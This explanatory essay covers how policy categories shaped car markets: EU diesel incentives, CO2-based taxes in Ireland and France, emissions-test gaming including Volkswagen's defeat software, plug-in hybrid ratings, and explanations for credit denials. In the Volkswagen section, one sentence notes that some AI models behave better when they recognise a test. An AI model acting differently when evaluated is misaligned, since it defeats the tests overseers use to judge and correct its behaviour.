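A petrol engine lights its fuel with a spark. A diesel engine compresses air until it is hot enough to ignite the fuel, and the higher compression gets more work out of each litre. Cames and Helmers cite a comparison in which 16 diesel models travelled about 35% farther per litre than their petrol equivalents. A litre of diesel also contains about 14% more carbon, so a diesel's CO2 emissions per kilometre, as a fraction of a petrol car's, should be

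1.14 / 1.35 ≈ 0.84

That is a saving of about 16%, and the comparison found 15%.

The heat and pressure also make nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides. A petrol car removes most of these with a three-way catalytic converter, which cannot remove them from diesel exhaust. A diesel needs separate equipment, such as a system that sprays a urea solution into the exhaust, and this adds cost and weight. In official tests, diesels emitted roughly ten times as much nitrogen oxide as petrol cars, and the gap was often wider on the road.

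### Four policies that favoured diesel

In 1998 ACEA, the European carmakers' association, voluntarily agreed with the European Commission to cut new cars' CO2 emissions to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. ACEA expected diesel engines to be one of the main ways to meet the target. Its president had asked for "no negative measures against diesel-fuelled cars". The final text referred more vaguely to the "unhampered diffusion" of CO2-efficient technologies, and the Commission agreed to review the commitment if national taxes interfered with those technologies.

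National governments then began to tax cars by their CO2 ratings. Britain has based its annual car tax on CO2 since March 2001. Only Britain and the Netherlands had such taxes in 2002, but 14 member states had them by 2008. Ireland and France introduced theirs that year, and neither scheme took account of nitrogen oxides.

Lower fuel duty on diesel long predated CO2-based car taxes. European governments adopted it in the 1970s to help hauliers and farmers after the oil crisis. *Fuel Taxation, Emissions Policy, and Competitive Advantage* (Miravete, Moral and Thurk, 2018) reports that Spain in the 1990s taxed diesel at about 32 cents a litre and petrol at 46. A litre of diesel contains more carbon, so diesel drivers paid only about 28 cents in tax for the amount of carbon in a litre of petrol. With its better mileage, the average diesel car travelled 63% farther on a euro of fuel than a comparable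 petrol car.

The EU also came to treat diesel cars as a separate category with looser nitrogen oxide limits. Its first common standard, Euro 1, applied the same limit to petrol and diesel cars in the early 1990s. Four years later, Euro 2 let diesels emit 40% more nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons combined than petrol cars, and from Euro 3 to Euro 5 their nitrogen oxide limit was about three times that for petrol cars. The United States made no such allowance, and Volkswagen and Mercedes stopped selling diesels there in 1993 and 1994 rather than redesign the engines.

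### How much of the boom policy explains

Miravete and colleagues tried to separate the effects of fuel duty and nitrogen oxide limits from the appeal of the cars themselves. They used almost every new car registration in Spain from 1991 to 2000 to estimate how buyers weighed price, size, power and fuel costs, and how manufacturers set prices in response. They then recalculated sales under different policies. For the stricter nitrogen oxide limit, they assumed the equipment needed to meet it would reduce fuel efficiency by 6.8% and add either nothing or €3,300 to the cost of making each diesel.

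| Diesel share of new cars in Spain | 1991 | 1995 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual policies | 12.8% | 32.9% | 53.7% |
| Diesel taxed at the petrol rate | 7.5% | 21.2% | 45.4% |
| Stricter nitrogen oxide limit, no extra production cost | 10.6% | 28.6% | 50.4% |
| Stricter nitrogen oxide limit, €3,300 extra production cost | 7.8% | 23.8% | 44.9% |

Each policy mattered, but diesel sales would have risen sharply under any of these alternatives. In 1989 Volkswagen introduced a turbocharged diesel engine that was quieter, cleaner and more reliable than earlier ones, and other European companies quickly followed. Diesels earned European carmakers 59% of their profits in Spain in 2000. If buyers had valued diesels no more than they did in 1991, that figure would have been 14%.

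The model may understate the effect of policy. It cannot separate the effect of better diesel engines from that of buyers' growing familiarity with them. If familiarity made diesels more attractive, a modest tax change in 1991 could have slowed their later spread. The model also assumes that manufacturers would have offered the same cars under different rules. How much each of the two policies contributed is also uncertain. An earlier draft, *Innovation, Emissions Policy, and Competitive Advantage* (Miravete, Moral Rincón and Thurk, 2015), attributed the spread of diesels to emissions policy and none of it to fuel taxes.

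A third of new cars in Spain were already diesels in 1995, which fits poorly with Cames and Helmers' view that the boom stemmed from the 1998 agreement and the negotiations before it. Their estimate that the boom put 45 million extra diesels on Europe's roads assumes that diesels would otherwise have levelled off at about 15% of all cars. The share would probably have risen well above that even without the policies that Miravete and colleagues studied.

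CO2-based taxes cannot explain growth that happened before governments introduced them. The taxes could have raised the diesel share further during the 2000s, particularly in countries where it was still low.

European manufacturers benefited from the boom, whatever its cause. In 1991 they made all but one of the 43 diesel models on sale in Spain, while their Asian competitors sold mostly petrol cars. Miravete and colleagues calculate that, with equal fuel taxes and a stricter nitrogen oxide limit, the EU would have needed a tariff of about 25% in 2000, rather than the official 10.3%, to keep imports at their actual level. This protection, which they do not claim regulators intended, gave a powerful industry a reason to defend the favoured category. When the Commission proposed in 2002 to let countries raise the duty on private motorists' diesel to the petrol rate, the European Parliament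 rejected the idea because it would hurt carmakers with an advantage in diesel.

### Ireland's 2008 tax change

Ireland offers better evidence on CO2 taxes themselves. In July 2008 it switched the basis of its vehicle taxes from engine size to CO2 emissions. The new purchase tax ranged from 14% of the selling price for cars emitting up to 120 grams per kilometre to 36% for those above 225 grams, and the annual tax ranged from €100 to €2,000. The buyer of a €25,000 car emitting 140 grams owed €4,000 in purchase tax and €150 a year. At 141 grams, the buyer owed €5,000 and €290 a year.

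The share of new cars in Ireland rated at 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre or less rose from 17% in 2007 to about 90% in 2011. Some of this would have happened anyway, since manufacturers were already making more efficient cars. Petrov and Ryan (2019), in *Vehicle Tax Design and Car Purchase Choices*, therefore used Britain as a comparison. New cars in Ireland and Britain had followed similar CO2 trends before 2008, and Britain's tax system changed little for years afterwards. Petrov and Ryan estimate that the Irish reform cut the average rating of new cars by 8 to 11 grams per kilometre, mainly because buyers switched to diesel. They had only national averages, so the true margin of error is probably wider than their statistics suggest.

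Both countries had the same EU exhaust limits, and some of the estimates account for changes in fuel prices, so this is fairly strong evidence that a tax on CO2 ratings can itself move buyers to diesel. In *The Impact of Tax Reform on New Car Purchases in Ireland*, Hennessy and Tol (2010) had predicted a dramatic shift to diesel, especially among cars with large engines, and saw the same pattern in early sales. Two Norwegian studies cited by Petrov and Ryan also found that CO2-based taxes increased diesel's market share.

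*Co-benefits?* (2013) projected that by 2020 the Irish reform would make CO2 emissions from private cars 7% lower than without it, and nitrogen oxide emissions 28% higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions were still expected to fall in every scenario, so the reform would slow the improvement in air quality but not reverse it.

The climate benefit was smaller than that projection. O'Riordan, Rogan and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of an emissions-based car tax policy on CO2 emissions*, reconstructed the Irish car fleet year by year and compared it with a version in which buyers had followed EU-wide trends. Without the reform, car emissions in 2018 would have been 2.8% higher. The reform saved 1.6 million tonnes of CO2 over ten years, at a cost of €684 a tonne. The comparison probably understates what CO2 taxes can do, because many other EU countries had them too. But the savings were smaller than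 the cars' ratings implied, because emissions on the road increasingly exceeded laboratory results.

### France's fees and rebates

The French government announced its scheme in October 2007 and began charging fees in January 2008. Buyers of new cars emitting 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre or less received rebates of €200 to €1,000 for most cars and €5,000 for electric ones. Buyers of cars emitting more than 160 grams paid between €200 and €2,600.

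A car rated at 120 grams earned a €700 rebate, and one rated at 121 grams earned €200. Cars in the 101-to-120-gram class rose from about 20% of sales at the end of 2007 to nearly 50% in early 2009. Yet D'Haultfoeuille, Givord and Boutin (2011) report in *The Environmental Effect of Green Taxation* that the average rating of new cars fell only about 5% below its previous trend. Many buyers had switched to cars just clean enough to qualify for a larger rebate. Manufacturers had no time to redesign their cars before the scheme began, so this early bunching came from buyers' choices. When carmakers have longer to prepare, they too can aim for ratings just below a threshold. León-Gómez, Teixidó and Verde (2024) studied such behaviour under Spain's CO2-based registration tax in *Vehicle taxes as a climate policy instrument*.

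D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues combined registration records from before and after the reform with a survey of how far households drove. They estimated that the scheme increased car sales by 13.2% and raised total CO2 emissions. The short-run figures below are for March to May 2008, and the long-run figures are for a typical quarter after the whole fleet has been replaced.

| Effect on CO2 emissions (thousand tonnes per quarter) | Short run | Long run |
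|---|---|---|
| Buyers choose cars with lower emissions | −80 | −895 |
| Cheaper fuel per kilometre encourages driving | +6 | +496 |
| People drive the additional cars | +10 | +1,691 |
| Factories build the additional cars | +232 | +232 |
| Owners change how long they keep cars | Not included | −495 |
| Total | +168 | +1,030 |

The total increase is 1.2% in the short run and 9.3% in the long run. If owners did not change how long they kept their cars, the long-run increase would be 13.7%.

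The long-run estimate is much less reliable. It assumes that the extra sales seen in one spring would continue for decades and leave France with about 8% more cars. It also leaves out any cleaner designs the scheme might encourage, although estimated emissions still rose when the economists assumed every model would become 5% cleaner.

The first two rows of the table add up to a reduction in both periods. The scheme steered buyers toward lower-emission cars, but its rebates were so generous that people also bought more cars. The government had meant the fees to pay for the rebates, but it lost €285 million in 2008. Smaller rebates or higher fees could have kept the incentive to choose a cleaner car while discouraging the extra sales.

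The categories may also have influenced buyers' preferences, not only the prices they paid. D'Haultfoeuille and Durrmeyer attribute 40% of the fall in new French cars' average CO2 emissions to a change in preferences, which occurred around the time France introduced energy labels and the fee and rebate scheme. If an official category makes a product more desirable, a manufacturer can earn more from it and has a stronger reason to redesign, even if the difference in burden between categories stays the same.

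### Did the diesel boom help the climate?

Between 1995 and 2003, new diesels emitted about 12.8 grams of CO2 per kilometre less than new petrol cars in official tests, with a range of 8 to 17.1 grams. Cames and Helmers argue that soot cancelled this advantage. Diesel soot consists largely of black carbon, which absorbs sunlight and warms the air. They took 50 milligrams of soot per kilometre, the legal limit for diesels before 2005, and assumed that 61.5% of it was black carbon, with 1,275 times the warming effect of the same mass of CO2 over a century:

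0.050 g × 0.615 × 1,275 ≈ 39 g of CO2 equivalent

A petrol car's soot came to about 1.3 grams on the same basis. The extra warming from diesel soot was therefore equivalent to about 38 grams of CO2 per kilometre, three times the CO2 saving.

The figure of 1,275 is the average of two published estimates, 680 and 1,870. The conclusion holds even with the lower estimate, which gives about 20 extra grams, but it depends on how much soot the cars really emitted. With the average figure, a diesel emitting less than about 18 milligrams of soot would still have had an advantage over a petrol car. Newer diesels with working filters emit far less than that, and Cames and Helmers put these cars' advantage at about 4 grams. They think the additional emissions from refining and transporting so much diesel fuel probably outweigh it.

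The CO2 saving from diesel also shrank as carmakers improved petrol engines and buyers chose more powerful diesels. Between 2001 and 2011, the average power of new diesels rose by 22%, compared with 7.5% for petrol cars. By 2010, new diesels emitted only 1.5% less CO2 than new petrol cars.

Helmers, Leitao and colleagues (2019) later modelled emissions from all European passenger cars between 1995 and 2015. Keeping diesel's share at its early-1990s level would have changed total CO2-equivalent emissions by less than half a percent. Widespread use of petrol hybrids and gas-powered cars would have cut them by 3.4%. Helmers worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent. Together they are good evidence that the boom did little to help the climate, but the stronger claim that it increased warming depends on uncertain estimates of soot.

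### The defence of CO2 taxes and the electric alternative

Supporters of the CO2 taxes can reasonably say that the taxes succeeded on their own measure. Irish buyers chose cars with lower CO2 ratings, and separate rules covered nitrogen oxides. If the EU had held diesels to the petrol limit for nitrogen oxides and made sure they met it on the road, the same taxes would have done much less damage to air quality. Some buyers would also have chosen efficient petrol cars, because the equipment for cleaner exhaust would have made diesels more expensive.

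This defence is weaker for countries that adopted the taxes late. In its 2002 proposal, the Commission had pointed out that diesels faced looser nitrogen oxide limits than petrol cars and emitted more soot. Ireland and France introduced their schemes six years later without adjusting for either problem. A government can favour a product for one trait and rely on other laws to limit its other harms, but it needs to check that those laws work.

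Manufacturers cannot qualify for incentives for fully electric cars by cutting CO2 while emitting more nitrogen oxides, because these cars have no exhaust. The category still leaves out emissions from power stations and factories.

In 2024, France limited its electric-car bonus to models with a good enough environmental score, based on estimated emissions from production. Malgouyres, Mayer and Nolden (2025) found that sales of models that lost the bonus fell by 60% relative to those that kept it. Many buyers presumably switched to another electric car, since the economists estimate that the reform reduced electric cars' share of the market by only 0.9 percentage points.

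The French results show that a category based on a broader measure of harm can strongly redirect purchases, but they do not show how much pollution the bonus prevents per euro spent. IPP's *The eco bonus malus scheme* points out that part of the subsidy goes to people who would have bought an electric car anyway. The 2024 reform, like the old diesel rules, also had an industrial purpose, as France wanted to encourage domestic production.

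## How emissions tests were gamed

The taxes and targets that favoured low-CO2 cars were based on a laboratory rating, not on what a car emitted in traffic. Manufacturers could lower that rating by building a more efficient car or by preparing the same car more carefully for the test. A tax office saw only the rating, so it could not tell which they had done.

### The old test and its legal loopholes

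Until 2017, European manufacturers tested cars on the New European Driving Cycle. A car stood on rollers in a warm laboratory while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds for just under 20 minutes. The simulated trip covered 11 kilometres at an average of 34 kilometres per hour, with gentle acceleration and a brief stretch at 120. Engineers knew the pattern in advance, so they could tune an engine for those speeds.

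The rollers had to resist the wheels as a real road and the air would. To find out how strongly, engineers first let the car coast in neutral on a track and timed how quickly it slowed. The resisting force is

F = m × Δv / Δt

where m is the car's mass, Δv the drop in speed and Δt the time it takes. A 1,500-kilogram car that needs 11 seconds to slow from 85 to 75 kilometres per hour faces a force of about 379 newtons. If a smoother track, harder tyres and tape over the gaps in the bodywork stretch that to 12 seconds, the force falls to 347 newtons. The laboratory would then set the rollers about 8% too light at that speed.

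Manufacturers could also test a light version of the car without optional equipment, charge the battery beforehand so that the engine didn't have to, and leave the air conditioning off. They could then declare a CO2 figure up to 4% below the measured one. Six separate reductions of 3% would lower a rating by 17% without changing the car that customers bought.

In its 2014 report *From Laboratory to Road*, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wrote that manufacturers appeared to be using flexibilities the rules permitted. It did not accuse them of breaking the law, and it pointed out that regulators had not originally designed the test to measure average fuel consumption or CO2 emissions.

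### How far the ratings drifted from the road

Burning a litre of a given fuel always releases about the same amount of CO2, so anyone with good records of fuel use can estimate a car's emissions on the road. The ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2017) used such records for about 1.1 million vehicles in eight countries. It found that new cars emitted about 9% more CO2 on the road than their ratings in 2001 and 42% more in 2016. The gap was already 28% in 2012, according to Transport & Environment's *Mind the Gap 2016*.

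Over the same 15 years, the average rating of new cars in the EU fell from about 170 grams per kilometre to 118, a drop of 31%. Adding the gap back gives

170 × 1.09 ≈ 185 g/km in 2001
118 × 1.42 ≈ 168 g/km in 2016

Emissions on the road fell by about 10%, and the saving in grams was only a third of the official figure. Drivers who keep fuel records may not be typical, but that affects the size of the gap between official and on-road emissions in any one year more than it affects the gap's growth.

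Better test preparation explains much of that growth. The ICCT's 2015 edition of *From Laboratory to Road* attributed more than half of the gap to leeway in the roller test. About a tenth came from technologies that save more fuel in the test than in ordinary driving. One example is a system that switches off the engine when the car stops, because cars stood still for nearly a quarter of the old test. Fitting such a system is a real change to the car's design, but the test rating overstates how much fuel it saves.

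US regulators publish a separate fuel-economy figure for buyers that is closer to real driving. They also use it to adjust their regulations, as the ICCT (2017) explains in a comparison of four markets. Such an adjustment can correct for a known gap between test results and real driving, but regulators have to update it as manufacturers find new ways to widen the gap.

### How carmakers met the EU standard

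The EU also set a binding limit on the average CO2 rating of each manufacturer's new cars, aiming for an 18% cut. The limit took full effect in 2015. A manufacturer could comply by selling more of its small models, making its models smaller or less powerful, adding fuel-saving technology, or gaming the test. In *Abatement strategies and the cost of environmental regulation*, Reynaert (2021) used market data from 1998 to 2011 to find out which of these options manufacturers chose.

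The first two responses are visible in sales figures and specifications. Reynaert found little of either, although companies had cut their ratings by 14%. They had relied on technology and gaming, which look identical in official data because both give a car of the same size and power a lower rating, so telling them apart requires evidence from actual driving.

The ICCT's figures suggest that the real part could have been small. If ratings fall by 14% while the gap grows from 9% to 28%, as it did between 2001 and 2012, emissions on the road change by a factor of

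0.86 × 1.28 / 1.09 ≈ 1.01

which means they do not fall at all. This is a pessimistic calculation, because some of the gap opened before the EU announced its standard. Reynaert himself concludes that the standard missed its target.

Reynaert then built a model of how buyers choose cars and how manufacturers set prices, and found that the standard's costs outweighed its benefits. A stricter test would have forced companies to buy more expensive technology, raising prices and cutting profits further. But he estimates that the extra reduction in CO2 and other harms would have been large enough to make the policy worthwhile.

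### Who gains from a false rating

Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, found that car buyers usually come out ahead when manufacturers game the tests, even though false ratings make them underestimate their fuel bills. Gaming costs a manufacturer less than new technology, and competition passes much of the saving on to buyers through lower prices. In simulations of the European market, the benefit of lower prices outweighed the harm from misleading information over a wide range of assumptions, even when buyers fully believed the ratings.

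If every car's fuel-use rating is 30% too low, buyers can still tell which car uses the least fuel. The false ratings mainly harm the people the standard was supposed to protect from climate change, and few of them will notice an extra gram of CO2. A regulator therefore can't count on customers to report this kind of gaming.

Reynaert and Sallee also calculated how much a single company gains by gaming when all its rivals are honest, and found that a policy that rewards low ratings roughly triples that gain. A larger difference in regulatory burden between categories therefore requires a better test.

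### What Volkswagen's software did

Taping up a car's bodywork gets it a flattering rating but doesn't change how its engine and exhaust controls work. Volkswagen went further by installing software in its diesels that detected an emissions test and turned the exhaust controls fully on only during the test, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

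According to the EPA's formal notice to the company, the software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A test on rollers is easy to recognise because the car follows a known pattern of speeds while nobody turns the wheel. Some AI models also behave better when they recognise a test, although their developers may never have intended this.

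Running the emissions controls all the time would have used more fuel in Volkswagen's older diesels, which caught nitrogen oxides in a trap and burned extra fuel to clean it. Many newer ones used a urea spray, which owners would have had to refill more often. The software let Volkswagen sell cars that met the US limit in tests without these drawbacks.

Ordinary laboratory tests could not have exposed the software, because it was designed to pass them. In a study for the ICCT, researchers at West Virginia University put portable exhaust analysers in three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. A BMW X5 mostly stayed within the limit, so diesel technology alone could not explain the Volkswagens' high emissions.

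DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* (2015) describes how this work, published in 2014, led regulators to the software. Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and offered a recall, but the repaired cars still emitted too much. It admitted using the software in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its next diesels without an explanation.

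### Cars, deaths and penalties

Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015) reported that the first allegations covered about 482,000 cars in the United States. Volkswagen had put the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

Barrett, Speth and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of the Volkswagen Emissions Control Defeat Device on US Public Health*, estimated that excess pollution from the cars sold in the US would cause 59 early deaths (95% confidence interval: 10 to 150). They combined road measurements with models of how the pollution spreads and affects mortality. Chossière, Malina and colleagues (2017) did similar work for 2.6 million cars sold in Germany, with a median estimate of about 1,200 early deaths across Europe.

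That is roughly one death per 8,000 cars in the United States and one per 2,200 in Germany. The limit in Germany was looser and cars there exceeded it by a smaller multiple, but many more people live downwind of them. Both figures are statistical estimates, and nobody can identify the individuals who died.

Volkswagen has paid more than €32 billion in penalties, mostly in the United States, according to Gulf News' *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial*. That is about €2,900 for each of the 11 million cars, probably much more than the company saved. In the earlier payoff model, this means F was very large. Volkswagen's managers must have either thought that p, the chance of getting caught, was very small or not considered it.

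Courts have taken much longer to decide which individuals were responsible. In 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and employees of fraud after a trial of nearly four years. Two received prison sentences and two received suspended sentences, but the judgment is under appeal. A trial of six more people, over more than nine million cars, opened in November 2026, with hearings scheduled until December 2028, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*. Civil disputes also continue, and in October 2026 a court in Celle voided Volkswagen's 2021 settlement with Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, as ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026) reports.

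### When is a gap illegal?

Other carmakers' diesels also emitted more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. About 1.6 million claimants in Britain argued that these cars contained defeat devices too. In July 2026 the court rejected most of the allegations it had examined, which concerned 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan.

Both sides agreed that the laboratory limits did not apply on the road. The claimants therefore had to show that the manufacturers had broken the separate ban on defeat devices. The judge, Cockerill (2026), called the legal definition of a defeat device less than helpful. According to the summary of the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a prohibited device must sense something about the test and must be there to make the emissions controls work better during it. It is not enough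 that the controls work less well on the road, for example in cold weather.

The claimants' lawyers, Leigh Day (2026), count three of the 20 vehicles as having prohibited devices. The High Court said that a broader definition would have covered at least one device from each of the lead manufacturers, though most of the allegations would still have failed. Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) reports that Cockerill refused permission to appeal in October, so the claimants would have to ask the Court of Appeal for permission. In November, Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reported Mercedes's argument that drivers had suffered no loss.

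The manufacturers say their cars have little in common with Volkswagen's, and software that protects an engine in cold weather does differ from software that recognises a test. But that difference doesn't help people who breathe the exhaust. When a law limits emissions only during the test, courts have to infer years later what the software was for, using engineering evidence that Cockerill found hard to interpret. A limit that also applied on the road would have made much of that inquiry unnecessary.

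### Plug-in hybrids and the assumption about charging

Plug-in hybrids have a combustion engine and a battery that owners can charge from the mains. Governments have favoured them with incentives, and their low ratings help carmakers to meet the EU's CO2 targets. The rating depends on an assumption about how people drive:

rating = U × C_battery + (1 − U) × C_engine

U is the utility factor, the assumed share of distance driven mainly on the battery, and it rises with the car's electric range. C_battery and C_engine are the car's emissions in each mode. For a car with an electric range of about 60 kilometres, the original EU formula assumed a utility factor of around 80%. If that car emits 150 grams of CO2 per kilometre on its engine and none on its battery, its rating is 30 grams per kilometre.

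New European cars now carry meters that record their fuel use, and the European Environment Agency has collected the readings since 2021. The Driven's *Real-world fuel consumption of plug-in hybrids is 300% higher than official ratings* (2026) reports that German researchers analysed data from about a million plug-in hybrids registered between 2021 and 2023 and found that the cars used about four times as much fuel as in official tests. In the example, that would mean 120 grams per kilometre, as if the engine had driven 80% of the distance and the battery 20%.

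The ICCT's *On the Way to 'Real-World' CO2 Values?* reports that average emissions on the road in 2023 were about five times the official value, and that the gap between the two was 50% larger than in 2021.

Ariadne, a German research project, attributes the gap to infrequent charging and heavy use of the engine. Employers often pay for the petrol in company cars, so the drivers save nothing by plugging in. The buyer gets the tax break and the manufacturer gets the credit towards its target at the sale, whether or not anyone ever charges the battery. A manufacturer can therefore benefit from the gap without tampering with the car as Volkswagen did.

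The EU is correcting the utility factor in two steps. The first applied to new models in 2025 and to existing ones in 2026, and the second is scheduled, according to Transport & Environment (2025). For the car in the example, the first step lowers the assumed electric share to about a half and the second to about a third, so its rating rises from 30 grams to 75 and then to 100, much closer to 120. The Oeko-Institut (2025), a German research group that worked on the fuel-meter analysis, derived its own realistic values from the data. It also reports that some have proposed suspending the coming adjustments, which would let manufacturers keep credit for electric driving that does not happen.

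### Repairing the tests

After the Volkswagen scandal, Europe added a test on public roads, which new models have had to pass since September 2017. Testers measure emissions with portable analysers like those the West Virginia researchers used. The route mixes town, country and motorway driving, so software can't identify the test from a fixed pattern of speeds. At first, cars could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, but legislators later reduced that allowance. Diesels approved under these rules have generally proved much cleaner in independent road measurements than those sold just before. The test still covers only certain ranges of conditions such as temperature and altitude, and it does not limit CO2.

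A new laboratory cycle, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), measures CO2. It lasts 30 minutes, covers 23 kilometres at higher speeds and takes account of optional equipment. Transport & Environment's *Mind the Gap 2015* predicted that the gap between test and real-world emissions in 2020 would be 23% under the new cycle, compared with 49% under the old one, and that the gap under the new cycle would rise to 31% by 2025.

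The results so far are at least as good as the forecast for 2020. The European Commission's first analysis of fuel-meter data found that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about 20% more CO2 than their ratings. An earlier ICCT analysis of German drivers' own records found a smaller gap, 8% for cars registered in 2018 and 14% for those registered in 2022. By either analysis, the gap is at most about half the 42% of 2016. Much of the improvement comes from higher ratings rather than cleaner cars, but a tax based on the new ratings at least tracks actual emissions more closely. The growth in the gap since 2018 suggests that manufacturers are learning to do well on the new test too.

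Independent checks make it riskier for carmakers to submit a specially prepared car for approval. Since September 2020, national authorities have had to test cars already on sale, and the Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. Previously, the national authority that had approved a car was mainly responsible for enforcement, and some of these authorities competed for carmakers' business.

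Fuel meters are the most thorough check because they record fuel use whenever a car is driven, so manufacturers have no separate test to prepare for. But they don't measure nitrogen oxides, and the EU still bases each new car's rating on laboratory tests. As long as it does, the low-CO2 category will be reliable only to the extent that those tests resemble ordinary driving, and regulators will have to keep checking this on the road.

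## Rules that favour explainable models: credit denials and clinical software

American lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons, which is easier to do with a simple model, but the law creates no favoured category. A separate American law on software for doctors does create one, by exempting certain programs from regulation as medical devices if a doctor can check the basis of their advice.

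### What a lender owes a rejected applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending. It also requires a lender to give its reasons, in an adverse action notice, when it refuses credit, closes an account, worsens an account's terms or declines to raise a credit limit. Congress hoped that having to give reasons would make lenders less likely to discriminate, and that applicants could use the reasons to correct mistakes or improve their credit.

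Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the notice to be specific and give the principal reasons for the decision. *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, collects the details. A lender can't simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and it may not leave out a principal one. If the age of the applicant's car counted against them, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor mattered.

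Regulation B does not specify how many reasons a lender must give for denying credit, but its official commentary advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. According to Skadden's *CFPB Applies Adverse Action Notification Requirement* (2024), that commentary has not changed materially in more than 20 years, so it predates most lenders' use of machine learning.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that used a credit score in its decision to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. A lender can't use one list to satisfy both laws, because these factors explain the score, while the principal reasons explain the lender's decision.

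### Reasons from a points scorecard

A traditional scorecard gives points for each factor and adds them up. In the invented example below, an applicant needs 190 points and has 130.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of applicants who just passed | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 60 | 75 | 110 |
| Card balances | 20 | 45 | 60 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 35 | 70 |
| New accounts | 35 | 40 | 45 |
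| Total | 130 | 195 | 285 |

The lender can find the reasons for the denial by subtraction. Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant scored 25 points lower on card balances, 20 lower on length of credit history, 15 lower on late payments and 5 lower on new accounts. If the notice gives two reasons, they will be card balances and length of credit history.

Regulation B's commentary allows this comparison, a comparison with the average of all applicants, or any other method that produces substantially similar results. Some lenders instead measure how far the applicant fell below the maximum for each factor, because they don't have to recalculate that baseline whenever the pass mark moves. By that method the applicant lost 55 points on length of history and 50 on late payments, so the notice no longer lists card balances. The reasons given therefore depend partly on the baseline,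 even when the model is very simple.

### Reasons from a boosted-tree model

Many newer credit models use boosted trees. A decision tree sorts applicants with a series of questions, such as whether they have used more than half their credit limit. Boosting builds hundreds or thousands of small trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it, and adds up their predictions. One variable may appear in many trees and have a different effect in each, so the model has no column of points to subtract.

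Lenders often use Shapley values to divide a prediction among its variables. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. The lender starts with a baseline applicant and switches the variables one at a time to the values of the person it rejected, recording how much each switch changes the prediction. Because the effect of a switch can depend on which ones came before it, the method averages over every possible order:

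φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the share of variable i, n is the number of variables, and v(S) is the prediction after switching only the variables in the set S. The sum covers every set that leaves out i.

Suppose a model uses two variables and estimates a 30% chance of default for someone who has used 90% of their credit limit and has a two-year credit history. The lender first compares this person with a typical approved applicant, who has used 20% of the limit and has a 12-year history. The model gives that applicant a 4% chance of default. Switching only credit use raises the estimate to 10%, and switching only the history raises it to 16%. In percentage points, the two shares are

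credit use: ½ × [(10 − 4) + (30 − 16)] = 10
length of history: ½ × [(16 − 4) + (30 − 10)] = 16

They add up to 26 percentage points, the whole difference between 4% and 30%. The main reason for the refusal is a short credit history.

Now the lender compares the same person with a typical applicant, approved or not, who has used 40% of the limit and has a four-year history. The model's estimate for that applicant is 14%. Switching only credit use gives 26%, and switching only the history gives 18%.

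credit use: ½ × [(26 − 14) + (30 − 18)] = 12
length of history: ½ × [(18 − 14) + (30 − 26)] = 4

The main reason is now high credit use, although the model, the applicant and the prediction are the same. Both calculations are correct. The first compares the applicant with people who got a loan, and the second with everyone who applied. With two variables, the notice would probably list both reasons anyway, but with hundreds of variables, the baseline can determine which four reasons the applicant sees.

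In practice a lender averages over a large group instead of using one typical person. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) reports that popular Shapley software often uses a random sample of the data used to build the model as its default baseline. Many lenders replace this with approved applicants, because they want to explain why someone was refused. FinRegLab, a non-profit that tests financial technology, wrote the framework with a working group of banks convened under a federal regulator.

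The lender also has to decide which variables to group together. In one of the framework's examples, the four largest Shapley values all come from late card payments, counted separately for bank and shop cards and over 30 and 90 days. Without grouping, the notice would contain four versions of one reason. Adding the four values together leaves room in the notice for high credit use, large unsecured debts and a recent bankruptcy. But a lender could also group variables so broadly that the applicant learns almost nothing from the notice, for example by combining late payments and card balances as "credit record".

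### Has the duty made models simpler?

Banks' own accounts of their practices are the best evidence that the duty affects design. According to FinRegLab, some lenders severely limit the complexity of their models so that they can explain them. They may restrict the depth of each decision tree, the number of variables or how variables can combine. Others build a more complex model and explain it afterwards with tools such as Shapley values, though most lenders use both approaches to some degree.

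A common restriction is the monotonic constraint, which forces a prediction to move in only one direction as a variable increases. Without one, a model may learn that people who hardly use their credit are riskier than moderate users, and that heavy users are riskier still. A notice that says "credit use too high" would be false if the model had penalised the applicant for using too little. With the constraint, more credit use can only raise the estimated risk, so the notice always gives the right direction.

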